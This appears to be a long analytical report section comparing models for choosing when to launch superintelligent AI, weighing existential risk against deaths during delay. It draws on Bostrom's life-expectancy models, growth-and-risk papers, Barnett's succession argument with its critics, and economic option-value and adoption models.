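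New technologies make the wait much more dangerous. *The Precipice* gives a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe this century from engineered pandemics, another 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from other human-made causes. McAleese combines these into a risk of about 8 percent, close to the book's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, this risk is about 0.09 percent a year, so Binder's 0.1 percent summarizes these estimates fairly.

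A yearly gain of one percentage point is still about eleven times larger. If research kept up that pace, waiting the full 50 years would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to about 95 percent. McAleese does not recommend waiting for centuries, because if research has diminishing returns, each extra year will eventually remove less AI risk than it adds in risk from other technologies.

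These numbers are all estimates. The 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is one philosopher's judgment about events that have never happened, and McAleese calls his own estimates very uncertain. If the true background risk were a third of 0.1 percent a year, the tolerated risk under the rule would be 0.3 percent, and if it were three times 0.1 percent, the tolerated risk would be 2.8 percent. Both are well below the 10 to 20 percent that Musk and Hinton gave for the danger from AI. Background risk would have to be about 1.2 percent a year to justify launching AI at a 10 percent risk. At that rate, humanity would have less than a one in three chance of surviving the next century without AI.

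### Danger from time and danger from progress

Spreading the 8 percent evenly over a century hides the difference between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the arrival of a technology that lets a small group engineer a pandemic. A delay always adds state risk, but whether it adds step risk depends on what happens to other technologies in the meantime.

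If biotechnology advances while AI waits, people will face engineered pandemics without advanced AI to help. McAleese sees this as the strongest reason to build AI sooner, though doing so leaves less time to make the AI safe. If biotechnology also slows, its dangers arrive later too, and the delay adds little risk beyond state risk. The tolerated risk would then be closer to the table's 1 in 3,500 than to 0.9 percent. McAleese favours slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, an approach known as differential technological development. It would require far more coordination than a pause in AI alone.

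Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing all technology has its own dangers. If dangerous technology already exists, standing still leaves people exposed to it for longer, whereas much of the earlier economic work treats a world that stops developing as perfectly safe. Faster development can bring protective technologies sooner. It also makes people richer and so willing to pay more for safety, which means risk may rise with wealth at first and later fall. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

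Aschenbrenner made a similar case with a 2020 model. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes it, faster growth makes each year more dangerous until safety catches up, but it also takes less time for society to become rich enough to invest heavily in safety, so there are fewer dangerous years.

Speed has a different effect on danger that comes from progress itself. According to a passage from the 2025 paper, quoted in 2PM's blog post about it, *Strategy* (2026), doing the same risky experiments earlier leaves the total danger unchanged. This holds if a given experiment is equally dangerous at any pace. If the yearly danger grows faster than the number of experiments per year, hurrying increases the total danger.

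An invented example shows how the risk from experiments combines with background risk. Suppose the world has to get through ten risky experiments. At one a year, each carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and doubling the pace doubles the risk of each. The total risk from the experiments is then about 10 percent if they take ten years and about 20 percent if they take five. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year, finishing five years sooner avoids only about half a percentage point of it, and the safest pace is about one experiment every three years. If background risk were 1 percent a year, the safest pace would be one experiment a year, and if it were zero, slower would always be safer.

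An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, allows that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed directly adds to the danger. Both are plausible for AI, where a developer in a hurry may cut testing short. The paper also concerns growth in general, and pausing one technology while people work to make it safe differs from general stagnation. The result is therefore a strong objection to stopping technological progress indefinitely, but a weaker one to a delay of a few years for safety work.

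AI can also be a source of state risk, because companies keep running their existing models during a pause. Gan discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1 percent a month. If a company stayed at that cap just by running its existing models, the risk would add up to about 11 percent a year. If we add this to background risk and assume that a successful launch would end it, the rule gives a tolerated risk of more than 50 percent. A pause that begins only after dangerous models are in use may therefore be worse than going ahead, unless it also makes those models safer.

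### If machines inherit the prize

All of these estimates treat an AI takeover as the loss of the whole prize. Barnett's objection that machines might carry on civilization without humans relies on strictly impartial utilitarianism, which counts everyone's wellbeing equally. On that view, a machine civilization with as much wellbeing would be just as good as a human one. He compares a takeover to the succession of generations, in which everyone now alive dies and others take their place. He thinks people who see an enormous difference between the two usually care about the survival of the human species as such, and he finds no basis for that in impartial utilitarianism.

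Critics replied that Barnett had given no evidence for his strong claim that a machine civilization would have comparable value. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Children share genes and culture with their parents, so each generation cares about much of what the last one cared about, but an AI system might care about very little of it. Barnett answered that developers train AI on human data and that commercial pressure will favour systems with complex preferences of their own. He thinks the evidence is too weak to show which civilization would be better.

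His appeal to ignorance is reasonable for AI systems in general, but less so for systems that had killed billions of people to get their way, because they would have shown that they gave those people's welfare little weight. They might still create a good civilization, but that seems less likely than if they had spared everyone.

Dividing the tolerated risk by the share of the prize that a catastrophe destroys shows how much the objection matters. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the tolerated risk is 0.9 percent if a catastrophe destroys the whole prize. If the machine civilization is equally likely to be worth as much as the human one or nothing, the expected loss is half the prize, and the tolerated risk rises to 1.9 percent. A launch at 10 percent risk would be justified only if the machine civilization's expected worth were at least about 91 percent of the prize, and a launch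 at 20 percent only if it were at least about 95 percent. A moderate chance that the machines' future would be good therefore strengthens the case for speed only slightly.

If the machine civilization is worth exactly as much, the objection succeeds, but it has a consequence few people would accept. Take the earlier prize of 100, with 1 unit for people now alive and 99 for later generations. A takeover would destroy only the 1 unit, while a disaster during the wait could destroy everything. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, launching at once would be best even if it had a 90 percent chance of killing every human. A year of safety work would add about 0.09 units of expected value by lowering that chance, but the background risk during the year would subtract about 0.1. Barnett does not accept this, because he gives special weight to people now alive. But then his case for speed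 depends on how much those people would gain or lose by waiting, and much less on what happens to the galaxies.

### If nobody can predict the far future

Barnett also objects that nobody can predict the effects of a delay so far ahead. A delay might prevent a disaster, or entrench human values worse than those AI would have developed. He argues that if a 51 percent chance that delay helps were enough to justify it, policy would flip with every small change in the evidence.

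Much of this uncertainty applies equally to launching now and launching later. Someone who doubts that people in a million years would have good lives has a reason to value the whole prize less, including the part that is supposed to justify hurrying. Lowering the value of every possible future by the same proportion doesn't change the best launch date.

The tolerated risk does change if people ignore distant benefits altogether. If they give no weight to anything more than a thousand years away, a year's delay loses about a thousandth of the prize, in addition to the background risk of 0.1 percent, and the tolerated risk roughly doubles to 1.9 percent. If they ignore everything beyond the next hundred years, it rises to about 9 percent. The argument for caution therefore needs a horizon of only a few centuries, which is enough to keep the tolerated risk in the low single digits, provided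 that safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year.

Uncertainty about that last figure weakens the case for caution more. Barnett doubts that delay reduces the risk at all. That doubt is about the next few years or decades, so it would apply even if everyone agreed about the far future. If safety work lowered the risk by only 0.5 percent a year, the tolerated risk would be 17 percent even for a prize that could last a billion years.

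## Life-expectancy models: people who die while the world waits

Most people alive today will die within a few decades, long before the galaxies lost to delay would matter to anyone. If a successful launch would have given them much longer lives, those who die during a delay permanently lose the whole prize. Their deaths are the strongest reason to doubt that the prize is postponable. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the existing-people view and asks which launch date would give people now alive the most years of life.

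### The basic model

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. He gives everyone the same constant chance of dying each year. Average remaining life is then one divided by that chance, so 40 years gives a death rate (m₀) of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of people that age die there each year, so the death rate (m₁) would be 1/1,400 and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the choice is now or never, these two lifespans give the tolerated risk of 97 percent.

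To let the launch wait, he adds a risk that starts at p₀ and falls at the rate of safety progress r. The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that each survivor then gains. The best wait is

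$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. The tolerated risk is therefore (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and the best wait is the time that the risk takes to fall to that level.

If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year (r = 0.105), the tolerated risk is about 19 percent. In Bostrom's results for that rate, the best choice is to launch at once if today's risk is 5 percent, wait eight months if it is 20 percent, and wait 9.4 years if it is 50 percent.

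If launching at once carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, the formula gives an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 9.4 years raises that to about 910, although a fifth of the people now alive die first. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to about 2 percent, but more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch. On these assumptions, the expected figure would be about 670 years, slightly worse than launching at once.

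The tolerated risk rises as safety progress slows. At 1 percent progress a year it is 69 percent, so someone who starts with a 50 percent risk should launch at once. With no progress, the limit returns to 97 percent, and under the model people should launch immediately even at a risk of 95 percent. They accept that risk because they will die anyway and waiting wouldn't improve their odds, not because they are especially impatient.

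### Why ever longer lives make little difference

The next table compares different lifespans after a successful launch, assuming the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Its figures come from the two formulas for tolerated risk.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Tolerated risk if the choice is now or never | Tolerated risk if the launch can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6% |
| 100 years | 60% | 12% |
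| 200 years | 80% | 15% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19% |

A larger prize raises the tolerated risk in both columns, as the usual reasoning expects. But when the launch can wait, the increase soon stops. Rewriting the formula shows why:

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r} = \frac{m_0}{m_0+r}\left(1-\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

The bracket on the right is the now-or-never limit. The fraction in front of it depends only on how fast people die and how fast safety improves, and here it is 0.19. The option to wait therefore cuts the tolerated risk to about a fifth of its now-or-never level, however long people would live afterwards. Since the bracket can't exceed 1, the tolerated risk can't exceed 19 percent, "even for an infinite prize", as Bostrom puts it.

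Once life after the launch is far better than life before it, the years before the launch matter little. The best launch date is then the one that gives people the best chance of reaching the new era alive, and making that era even better doesn't change which date that is.

This is consistent with the claim that a larger prize can call for more caution, because people who die during the wait lose any extra centuries of life they would have gained, and the loss rate stays at 2.5 percent. The option to wait still matters more than the size of the prize. A launch that offers 1,400 years but can be postponed justifies less risk than a now-or-never launch that offers 60 years.

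### Discounting and the quality of life

In the basic model, a year of life counts the same whenever people live it. Bostrom also tries discount rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent, and cases where life after the launch is better as well as longer. The table gives the best wait when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The 9.2 in the first row is calculated from his formula, and the other waits are figures he reports.

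| Discount rate | Life after launch as good as now | Life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Discounting delays the launch in the first column and hastens it in the second because it has two opposing effects. It lowers the value of any benefit that is postponed, which favours haste, but it also lowers the value of the distant centuries of life that a launch could bring, which favours caution. At 3 percent, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years of ordinary life are worth about 18. With discounting, the launch therefore offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, so they have more reason to protect their present lives.

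If life also becomes twice as good, part of the prize arrives right after the launch. Discounting hardly shrinks that part, so an impatient person wants it soon. Under Bostrom's formula, with safety improving by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate brings the launch forward if life afterwards is at least about a quarter better than now, so people who expect AI to make life much better can't use impatience as an argument for delay.

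He also allows for people who dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, although their average remaining lifespan would be the same as if they didn't play. In his main version, the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74, so each added year matters slightly less than the one before. With a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good and a starting risk of 50 percent, this lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

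That is mild caution. Someone with these preferences would turn down the coin toss but would accept up to a 40 percent chance of death to double their lifespan. They would need a power of about 0.06 to refuse any risk above 20 percent for a life 35 times longer, in a now-or-never choice without discounting. Bostrom's estimates, taken from health economics, range from 0.65 to 0.85. They describe how people value lifespans of ordinary length, so applying them to choices about living for a thousand years is a large extrapolation.

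### A short pause late in development

Safety research may speed up when researchers can study the system they intend to launch. Bostrom therefore separates the years before such a system exists from a pause between its completion and its launch. In one of his scenarios, the first period lasts five years and the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. These runs use the 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and the mild dislike of gambling.

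If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 20 percent it is less than four months, and with 80 percent it is three years. Many of his other scenarios also give exactly 1.3 years, because the tolerated risk jumps at that point. In the 50 percent case, the risk has fallen to about 30 percent when the system is ready and to about 15 percent after a 1.3-year pause. While safety improves by 25 percent a year, the tolerated risk is about 12 percent (leaving out the dislike of gambling), so waiting is still worthwhile. When progress slows to 10 percent a year, further waiting achieves less, so the tolerated risk rises to about 25 percent and the system becomes safe enough to launch, even though its risk is the same as the day before.

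He then lets people choose how fast to reach the pause. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 20 percent, they should skip the first five years and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch four years sooner than with the best pause on the normal schedule, at a risk of about 10 percent instead of 8. His motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is based on this result.

The advice to pause late is more convincing than the advice to hurry first, because a pause is most useful when researchers are learning fastest, whatever the exact rates are. Hurrying seems to do little harm in the model because the only safety it gives up is the research that would have been done in the skipped years. If developers in a hurry also build a more dangerous system, or if people need those years to prepare to control it, the model understates the harm of hurrying. The case for pausing late still assumes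 a burst of progress, and it requires someone who can hold back a finished system while rivals catch up.

Researchers will also learn how dangerous the system is while they work on it. In another version of the model, people don't know at first whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk has a 30 percent chance of failing each test. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In the scenario with five years of preparation, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let people launch sooner. A rule that responds to evidence is therefore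 better than a fixed date, provided those in charge follow it when the tests go badly.

### If ordinary medicine improves first

People lose less by waiting if they live longer. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that, within five years and without superintelligence, cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent. If superintelligence were then launched 50 years from now, about as many of today's people would die waiting as would die in less than ten years at current death rates. Most would still be alive to benefit after half a century of safety research.

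He also runs the late-pause scenarios with the death rate falling to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a system is ready. In the scenario with five years of preparation and a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.1 years. People still want the better life that follows the launch and, at a 3 percent discount rate, want it soon, which keeps the pause from being longer. In the basic model, which includes neither the better life nor discounting, m₀ would equal m₁ and the tolerated risk would be zero, because launching would offer only a cure people already have.

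He doubts that medicine will improve so quickly, because new treatments need long trials and must then reach billions of people. If the death rate changes sharply when AI becomes very capable, he thinks it is more likely to rise, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. Doubling the death rate in the same scenario shortens the best pause from three years to 1.3 if the starting risk is 80 percent, but doesn't change it if the risk is 20 or 50 percent.

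These are reasonable doubts about a breakthrough in the next few years, but they are much weaker over several decades. The result also shows that funding research on ageing reduces the harm of waiting, because every treatment that reaches people without a launch removes part of the reason to hurry.

### How many people die in a year of delay

The 2.5 percent loss rate is the most important number in the basic model, and it is much higher than the share of people who die each year. Bostrom says about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of a world population of about 8.2 billion. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are original to this report.

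The two figures differ because real deaths are concentrated in old age. A population with an average of 40 years left would lose 2.5 percent of its members in the first year only if people of every age had the same chance of dying. Most people are at little risk this year and at much greater risk in several decades. If a launch would make everyone young again, the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, and a death rate of 2.5 percent overstates that number more than threefold.

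With a loss rate (w) of 0.76 percent and safety progress (r) of 10 percent a year, the simple rule w/(w + r) gives a tolerated risk of about 7 percent for launching now. Subtracting the value of the ordinary life that people enjoy while waiting lowers it to about 6 percent. Both are about a third of the 19 percent in the basic model.

The death rate will rise from 0.76 percent as people alive today age, because the existing-people view leaves out the babies who would keep the average down. Suppose the rate rises by 3.7 percent a year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years. It then reaches about 1.1 percent after ten years and 2.3 percent after thirty. The best waits change as follows.

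| Risk today | Best wait with a constant death rate of 2.5% | Best wait with a death rate that starts at 0.76% and rises |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 10% | none | 3 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 15 years |

The difference is largest for risks of 10 to 20 percent, the range that Musk and Hinton have given. In this range, launching at once or within months is best in the basic model, but waiting for years is best with a more realistic death rate. With that death rate and a 50 percent risk today, the 30-year wait gives about 930 expected years of life, compared with 700 from an immediate launch.

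The correction matters less to people who discount the future and expect life to become much better. If they discount at 3 percent and expect life to be twice as good after the launch, the correction lowers the risk they would tolerate from about 25 to 16 percent. Part of their objection to waiting is impatience, which doesn't depend on how many people die.

Babies born during the wait further complicate the plan, because they will be existing people when the launch date comes. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that a new generation may have its own reasons for delay. Suppose people plan a 15-year wait today because the risk is 50 percent. If the population 15 years from now again has a death rate of 0.76 percent, it will want to wait until the risk is about 6 percent, which takes about five more years. As long as safety keeps improving, these extensions won't postpone the launch forever.

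### People with different amounts of time left

An average also hides large differences between people, because the risk each person should tolerate depends on their own chance of dying this year. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should accept a launch risk of up to about 48 percent. For someone with a 1 percent chance, the limit is about 8 percent. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, it is about zero, because their death rate is already as low as a successful launch would make it. This person still has a lot to gain eventually, but a year's delay would take away almost none of it.

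Bostrom recognizes that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy have more reason to want an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, a position called prioritarianism, therefore favours an earlier date. This still applies to poor countries, despite their younger populations, because he finds that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

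The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If dying before about 70 is a misfortune and living much longer adds little, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is considerably later. He rejects this view because it treats old age as if illness, loneliness and decline always came with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how to weigh an 80-year-old who wants the launch now against a 20-year-old who would be much safer in ten years.

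### Counting later generations

The existing-people view leaves out the benefits to later generations, which are the durable part of the prize. Suppose those benefits are lost only through the background risk of 0.1 percent a year, while people now alive die at 0.76 percent a year. If all later generations together count as much as the people now alive, the combined loss rate falls to 0.43 percent a year and the tolerated risk falls from about 7 percent to 4 percent. The tolerated risk falls to about 1.6 percent if later generations count nine times as much, and to 1 percent if they count 99 times as much. In the last case, using the 2.5 percent death rate instead of 0.76 percent would raise the tolerated risk only to 1.2 percent.

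When the risk is already low, the loss rate is also the amount of risk that a year of delay must remove to be worthwhile. This is about 2.5 percentage points with the basic model's death rate, about 0.7 with today's actual death rate, and 0.1 for a prize that belongs almost entirely to later generations. Someone who would delay the launch by a year for each 0.1-point reduction in extinction risk is therefore treating the prize as almost entirely durable.

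Barnett would accept a one-year delay that removed ten percentage points of risk but refuse a ten-year delay that removed one, so he rejects the rate of 0.1 points a year. Both answers make sense on the existing-people view. Given the rising death rate, about 9 percent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay would have to remove seven or eight points of risk to be worthwhile.

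### The debate over the paper

Most of the published criticism is about that choice of whose interests count. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom finds it striking that Bostrom now considers only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom says openly in his paper that he leaves other perspectives for later work. Haggstrom regards this as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion, because readers may act on it before anyone writes about the other perspectives.

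Bostrom replied to similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He doesn't regard the existing-people view as correct all things considered, but thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible moral theory has some of the votes. This approach makes it useful to work out what each theory implies before combining them, which is a fair defence of the calculation. It is harder to defend the paper's main analogy this way, which compares superintelligence to surgery for a fatal illness. The paper presents the analogy as the appropriate one, but it suits the existing-people view, since humanity as a whole doesn't have a fatal illness merely because each of its members will die.

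Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a narrower objection in the same discussion. Even if only existing people count, many of them want their children to survive and humanity to continue, and a calculation of life-years leaves those wishes out. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives in his paper, but he expects its effects roughly to cancel, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. As Haggstrom points out, this covers only relatives who are already alive. Concern for future descendants isn't offset in this way, because people who haven't been born aren't at risk of dying before the launch.

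How much people care about distant descendants is disputed. One participant in the online discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. A critic of the paper argued that governments do care about later generations, since they plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones and often leave their successors in debt. The critic granted that governments don't care about both equally, but said that caring less about later generations is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This distinction is important for the launch date, because the tolerated risk would fall by almost half even if the concerns of existing people gave all later generations together only as much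 weight as the people now alive.

The same critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. In the now-or-never model, a 4 percent chance of very long life justifies a 96 percent chance of killing everyone. A generation that followed this reasoning and believed it had such a chance would have taken it, and most likely nobody would be alive today. This is a strong objection to using the existing-people view to guide a whole society, since ancestors who held it would have ignored our interests.

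Another commenter compared two launches. The first has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The second is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest about 1,400 years each. The two are equal in the model, yet most people would find the second abhorrent, and the first is even worse if later generations count at all, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, which doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. That distinction is weaker if developers know the risk is high and launch anyway.

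Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept such gambles for themselves. He suggests asking someone what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He expects the person to be bewildered, not to answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. He is guessing at the answers, but he is right that the paper infers people's willingness to gamble from studies of much smaller choices.

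His last objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection doesn't depend on the numbers, because a launch could raise everyone's life expectancy and still wrong people who had refused to take part. But a delay also imposes deaths on people who may not have agreed to it, including patients who would gladly accept the risk of a launch. A vote could make either decision more legitimate, though the people with the least time left would be a minority of voters.

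## Economic models: learning before an irreversible step, and discounting

In most of the life-expectancy models, people know how dangerous a launch is and how fast the danger is falling. But a real design is either sound or flawed, and people may learn which by waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper and Claude Henry in another worked out how much such information is worth to someone facing an irreversible decision.

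### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that people could either preserve or develop. Even if the two uses look equally valuable on average, preserving the area has an extra value, because people can still develop it later if they learn that would be better, whereas they can't restore it once it's developed. Economists call this option value. It exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk, but it disappears if nothing people could learn would change their decision.

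Launching AI is a similar one-way step. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a design is sound, in which case launching it now yields the whole prize V, and a 10 percent chance of a flaw that destroys everything. Waiting reveals which it is. A sound design then yields V − 2, because of the delay, and engineers can repair a flawed one well enough to save 60 percent of V. The gain from waiting is

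$$0.9(V-2) + 0.1(0.6V) - 0.9V = 0.06V - 1.8.$$

That is 4.2 if the prize is 100 and 58.2 if it is 1,000. If the prize is below 30, launching now is better.

The gain grows with the prize because a repair saves a share of V, while the delay loses a fixed amount. If the delay instead loses 2 percent of any prize, the gain is always 4.2 percent of V, so a larger prize increases the gain but doesn't change the decision. The gain also depends on the test. If the test finds only half of the flaws, the gain falls to 1.2 for the smaller prize and 28.2 for the larger one.

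If engineers can find the flaw but can't repair it, a larger prize no longer strengthens the case for waiting. People would call off the launch, giving up the prize but keeping the status quo, worth S. The gain from waiting would then be 0.1S − 1.8, which doesn't depend on the size of the prize, V.

In ordinary business, a larger payoff usually favors investing sooner. Suppose a factory costs 50 to build and will earn V with 90 percent probability and nothing otherwise. A year of market research would show which, but the delay would lose 2 percent of the earnings. By waiting, the company avoids a 10 percent chance of wasting 50, which is worth 5, and gives up expected earnings of 0.018V. It therefore gains 3.2 by waiting if V is 100 but loses 13 if V is 1,000. This differs from the AI case because the company can lose only its fixed building cost, whereas a failed AI launch would lose the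 prize itself.

### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this kind of choice for a technology that can spread through the whole economy. Their model has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology's quality (Q_N) grows at rate g_N, faster than the old technology's (Q_O), which grows at g_O. A planner chooses when each sector should switch. The planner is risk-neutral and values total output minus damage, discounted at rate ρ.

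The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which the model treats as a disaster. A disaster is coming with probability μ, and if so, it arrives at rate λ. After it arrives, a sector that uses the new technology still produces αQ_N a year but also does damage of δQ_N, where δ differs between sectors. With probability η, such a sector cannot switch back to the old technology.

As long as no disaster arrives, the planner becomes more confident that none will. With the paper's numbers, μ starts at 20 percent and falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The speed of this learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched.

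A sector should switch once

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left-hand side is the extra output per year. The right-hand side is the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster (μλ) times the chance of being stuck (η) times the value a stuck sector loses. That value is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output.

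The paper's most surprising result is that faster growth in the new technology can make slower adoption best. This happens only if damages grow with the technology's quality and exceed its output. Faster growth then makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the benefits more postponable because a short delay loses a smaller share of them. Leaving the old technology aside, the new technology's future output is worth αQ_N/(ρ − g_N) today, where ρ is the discount rate and g_N is the technology's growth rate, so a year without it loses a share ρ − g_N of the total. With a 4 percent discount rate, raising the growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percent a year makes that future output worth seven times as much and reduces the share lost in a year's delay from 1.4 percent to 0.2 percent.

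In the paper's illustration, the planner takes about 40 years to switch every sector at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one. The next table applies the model's formula to these and other growth rates, with the paper's remaining assumptions unchanged: the old technology grows at 2 percent, damages range from one to five times output, half of the sectors get stuck, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average.

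| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Last sector switches | Chance that a disaster is still coming when the last sector switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | year 18 | year 43 | 2.8% |
| 3.0% | year 13 | year 41 | 3.1% |
| 3.4% | year 11 | year 44 | 2.7% |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 59 | 1.3% |
| 3.9% | year 9 | year 70 | 0.7% |

The result holds, but only over part of the range. Raising growth from 2.6 to 3 percent brings full adoption slightly forward. Above about 3 percent, faster growth delays it, and the delay becomes long only when growth is close to the discount rate. The proof in the paper's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the exact condition. At time t, faster growth reduces adoption if

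$$\left(1+(\rho-g_N)t\right)\left(1+\frac{\mu\lambda\eta}{\rho-g_O}\right)\frac{Q_O}{Q_N} < \alpha.$$

This always becomes true eventually, because the new technology's lead keeps growing. But at 2.6 percent growth it takes about 250 years, long after every sector has switched.

The first sector to switch, whose damages exactly equal its output, is also an exception because it switches sooner when the technology grows faster. A disaster that only made a sector's output worthless would therefore not produce the surprising result. Nobody in the model can repair the technology after a disaster, so a planner who has held back keeps the old technology but still loses the new one, as in the example of the flaw that engineers can find but not repair. The planner is cautious because a stuck sector would do more harm than good, not because waiting preserves the prize.

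Extinction could still count as damage of that size. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption, so killing everyone would destroy much more than the value of the lost output.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption if damages are smaller than output, or if a disaster would do the same amount of damage however advanced the technology is. They argue that many of the dangers people expect from AI do grow with its capabilities. For example, a better language model can write more convincing disinformation. This is plausible for deliberate misuse and loss of control, but less so for harms such as students learning less, which even a modest system could cause.

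A less plausible assumption is that the new technology improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it. AI companies pay for development partly with revenue from customers, so adoption may affect the pace. If quality started to grow only at adoption, a year's delay would lose about 4 percent of the new technology's value at either growth rate, so faster growth would no longer make the prize more postponable.

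Private firms would adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a firm's own damage is the square root of the damage to society. The last firm then switches about 13 years too early at the slower growth rate and 19 years too early at the faster one. A tax equal to the expected harm to others would correct this if it could vary by sector. A government could also bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and let the others choose freely.

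### If people learn only by using AI

Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that time alone brings knowledge. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in final form in 2025) contrasts learning in the laboratory with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so a society that adopts no AI in that period has no chance of discovering the harm then.

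If society can reverse adoption, learning by doing is a reason to hurry. Suppose there are two periods, and the second counts 90 percent as much as the first. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 but also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. A planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If adopting AI reveals whether it is harmful, the limit rises to about 39 percent, because the planner can stop after one bad period.

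If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes both optimists and pessimists more moderate. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 20 percent would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but with learning should start with about 69 percent of the economy. A planner who puts it at 27 percent would not adopt AI at all without learning, but with learning should start with about 45 percent.

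Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* claims to turn the precautionary argument "on its head". That claim is too strong when adoption is irreversible, because an optimist still has a reason to hold back.

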